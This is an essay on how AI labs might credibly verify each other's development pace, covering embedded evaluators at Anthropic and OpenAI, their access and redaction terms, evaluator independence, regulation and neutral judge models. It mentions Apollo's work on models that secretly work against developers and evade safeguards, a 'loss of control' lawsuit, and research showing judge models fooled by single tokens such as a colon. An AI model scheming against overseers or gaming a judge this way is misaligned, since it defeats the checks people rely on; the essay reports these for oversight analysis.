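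Letting a company block evaluators' reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20 of them. The company blocks those 20 reports, along with 20 favourable ones to protect trade secrets, so the public sees 60 favourable reports. A reader who knows that a particular assessment was completed but never published should put the chance that it found a serious problem at 50%. A reader who doesn't know about the missing assessments has no reason to worry. Evaluators' right to disclose that a company has blocked or cut something therefore matters almost as much as their right to publish.

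### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Altman had also promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in one row, is training that rewards a model for good results.

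| Arrangement | What the assessors examine | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
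| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Approved staff only, and OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with more on request | Redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
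| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internals | "Deep access," without further detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

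Because of the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, rivals would learn nothing about hidden internal progress from Transluce's public report. This is a large gap because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, such progress is what makes cheating worthwhile. A foundation committee could act on the full version, but a rival would have to trust that committee.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the use of employees' accounts, which can reveal what written records omit.

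OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods," which can delay a report. A delay is reasonable when a report describes an unfixed security flaw. It would be harmful in an agreement on pace, because a cheating lab can extend its lead until the others find out.

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments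 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, which may make its staff more cautious about talking. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

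Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments in the agreements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be essential for a commitment to slow development.

### A verdict without the evidence

The first major test of these arrangements came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic and METR had started the project before the embedded programme, but under similar rules. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's staff did not all agree, and some remained uncertain.

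METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

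Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk that worried METR.

His argument is plausible, but an arbiter can't remove the need for trust. Readers no longer have to take Anthropic's word for its pace of progress, but they have to take METR's. METR's assessment is valuable to a rival that trusts METR, but a rival that suspects METR of favouring Anthropic learns little more than it would have from Anthropic itself.

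METR's presence at two companies also creates a difficulty, because the labs fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The measures they discussed include having lab staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR already separates its teams, and even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. According to METR's description of its confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

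These barriers make labs more willing to share information, but an agreement on the pace of development requires somebody to compare the labs. METR partly solved this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, it published a single report covering them all.

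### How independent the evaluators are

The blogger SE Gyges makes the most detailed case against METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

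METR's funding is harder to interpret. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. Gyges also points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

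OpenAI's assessors face similar questions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

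METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. It also has other sources of money, with around $71 million in commitments raised in six months, according to its August funding update. AI companies and safety officials defend the personal ties by pointing out that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading lab are well qualified to evaluate its models. People might trust an evaluator with no connection to the field more, but it might also be easier to deceive.

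A more obvious conflict of interest arises when the company under review pays its evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

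METR's conduct is some evidence that the developers it evaluates have not captured it. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had recognised its own warning threshold. But METR still agreed that the risk was low, and even a friendly evaluator could make criticisms this limited. A finding that would stop a profitable release would be a much better test of METR's independence.

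There is also direct evidence that evaluators hold back. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also acknowledged that its working relationships with companies had influenced such calls. Evaluators can hold back without being bribed or threatened, simply because they want to be invited again.

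More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for outside assessments. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. None of these conditions would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator.

Meta's Oversight Board shows what a company can and can't achieve by setting up its own judge. The company, then called Facebook, created the board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts, and the board began work in 2020. Facebook put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it couldn't cut off the board's money after an unwelcome ruling. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, and the board has often overruled the company.

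But Meta controls what lies outside those rulings. The board's recommendations on general policy aren't binding, and when it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, Facebook declined to answer some of its questions. In January 2025, Meta overhauled its moderation rules, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. Supporters can point to the board's secure funding and binding decisions, which METR lacks at Anthropic. Critics can reply that the board judges single posts while the company makes the important choices alone. An AI evaluator would be similarly limited if it could examine one training run but not the decision to start the next.

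### An industry standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry standards body modelled on financial self-regulation in the United States. There, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, supervises the firms that buy and sell securities for the public. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees provide much of its budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its rules.

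A similar body for AI would solve some of the problems with embedded evaluators. The labs would pay into a common fund, so no evaluator would depend on the company it was assessing. The body, rather than the labs, would choose the evaluators and apply one set of terms to everyone. It could also compare the labs' progress without revealing any lab's secrets to the others.

FINRA's power, however, comes from the law. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a lab could leave as soon as it disliked a finding, and a member that expected this would have less reason to comply. Smaller developers might also fear that the largest labs would write rules that suited themselves. Aidan Gomez raised this objection to letting a few companies set the terms, and it overlaps with the antitrust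 problem.

No such body appears to have started work by the end of November. Curi reports that a White House official told Axios in September that the top companies needed to reach a consensus because "they haven't agreed on anything." Companies signed an accord later that month, but it created no organisation to enforce standards.

### What a government could compel

Amodei's November essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes to put several of these voluntary measures into law. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

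Such a law would change labs' payoffs as well as the information they have, and escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A lab that discovers a rival's violation can only complain or speed up its own work, but a government can stop the violator.

The proposed waiting period would give evaluators about nine to 13 weeks. That is enough for an assessment like Transluce's six-week pilot, but Anthropic supplied the data for METR's November assessment over about 11 weeks, which would use up most of a 90-day wait. Apollo's assessment will take four months, longer than even a 90-day wait. Evaluators could start during training or work faster, but the current pilots suggest that the waiting period leaves little time for disputes over access.

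David Sacks called this plan regulatory capture, as he had called the earlier push for oversight. Other critics worried that Anthropic was asking for too little. After a draft bill from the company leaked in October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Calvin's complaint that the draft also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a lab's systems. Amodei replied to Calvin at length and listed costly steps that Anthropic had taken for safety. Calvin's objections were to the October draft, so they apply to the November essay only where it kept the same terms.

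A government also has interests of its own. The Pentagon buys AI from some labs and barred Anthropic from its work earlier in the year. If officials had the power to block training, a lab in a dispute with the administration could reasonably fear that they would use it against the lab. Clear legal tests and a right of appeal would reduce that fear, but appeals take time, and a government that acts quickly on uncertain evidence will sometimes stop a safe project. A US agency would also do little to reassure China, which would see it as representing the United States.

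States can act through the courts without new federal powers. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over documents that an evaluator invited by the company might never see. But a lawsuit usually starts after the harm has happened and may take years.

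### A neutral model as judge or mediator

When software agents disagree, they can refer the dispute to another model. A judge model reads both sides' evidence and gives a verdict, while a mediator helps the agents reach an agreement or acts on their behalf.

A model has one advantage over any human arbiter because its operators can erase its memory. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party. Each side would give it private data in a controlled environment, and the model would release only an agreed kind of answer and keep no memory of the data. Two labs could in principle learn which was further ahead without revealing anything else. They would still have to trust the environment, and the model would have to judge correctly.

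A mediator that acts for the agents can remove the need for them to trust each other. In the stag hunt, for example, two agents could each have the option of handing their decision to a neutral program. If both do so, the program cooperates for both. If only one does, the program plays safe on its behalf. An agent that uses the program gets 10 if its partner also uses it and 3 if not, so it never does worse than by playing safe. The same program works in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that stays out can't exploit one that signed up. The method suits agents better than companies, because an agent can hand over control of an action completely, while a company would find it much harder to give a program irrevocable control of its research.

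A judge model has to work out who is right, which takes more than applying a fixed rule. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of answers to difficult questions, one correct and one subtly wrong. GPT-4o, then a leading model, did only slightly better than guessing. Today's models would almost certainly do much better on those questions, but the disputes they might have to judge are also harder.

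The Hugging Face investigation is a more recent and realistic example, since METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Human investigators could correct some of these mistakes, but nobody would be there to correct them if agents settled disputes in seconds.

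Judge models can also favour their own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate justified preferences from bias. Much of the preference was justified, because stronger models often gave the better answer. But when a model had answered wrongly, it still tended to prefer its own answer, and stronger models did this more. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

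Choosing a judge from another company does not fully prevent bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. In a dispute between two agents, the one that more closely resembles the judge would have an unintended advantage.

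Agents can also manipulate a judge deliberately. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether an answer matched a reference solution. The models often accepted "answers" that consisted of only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Training a judge on such tricks made it much more resistant to them. But an agent that can run its own copy of the judge can try new tricks in private until one works, then submit only that one. Parties that insist on inspecting the judge beforehand may therefore make it easier to fool.

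### One point of failure

When many labs rely on one arbiter, its mistakes mislead all of them at once. Suppose ten labs rely on an arbiter that is wrong 5% of the time. All ten are then wrong together 5% of the time and right together the other 95%. If each lab instead has its own equally accurate assessor, and the assessors make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten are wrong together is practically zero, but the chance that all ten are right falls to about 60%.

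A shared arbiter is therefore better when a plan needs everyone to act on the same facts, and worse when a shared mistake would be disastrous. If the arbiter wrongly declares a model safe, labs will have no conflicting finding to make them hesitate. Lies from a central source also do more damage, as the lying hub in the star network showed.

An arbiter that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR had two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case. A leak of several labs' unreleased research would do more harm than a leak from one lab, and it would probably make the labs unwilling to let evaluators in.

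Parties that distrust each other may not agree on an arbiter. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs, and some critics object to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI. According to Curi, people suggested alternatives in September that included commercial evaluation firms, the programmer John Carmack, and Musk's idea that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Each suggestion addresses one suspicion but introduces another. A commercial firm may want the labs as clients, and a rival lab would have the skill to find faults but also a reason to exaggerate them.

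Commercial arbitration partly solves this problem by having each side name one arbitrator and those two choose a third, so neither side has to accept the other's candidate as the sole arbiter. A panel also makes fewer mistakes if its members' mistakes are independent. If each of three arbiters is wrong 5% of the time, a majority will then be wrong only 0.7% of the time. In AI, though, the qualified candidates often know each other, get money from the same donors and learned their methods in the same few organisations, so three of them may well make the same mistake.
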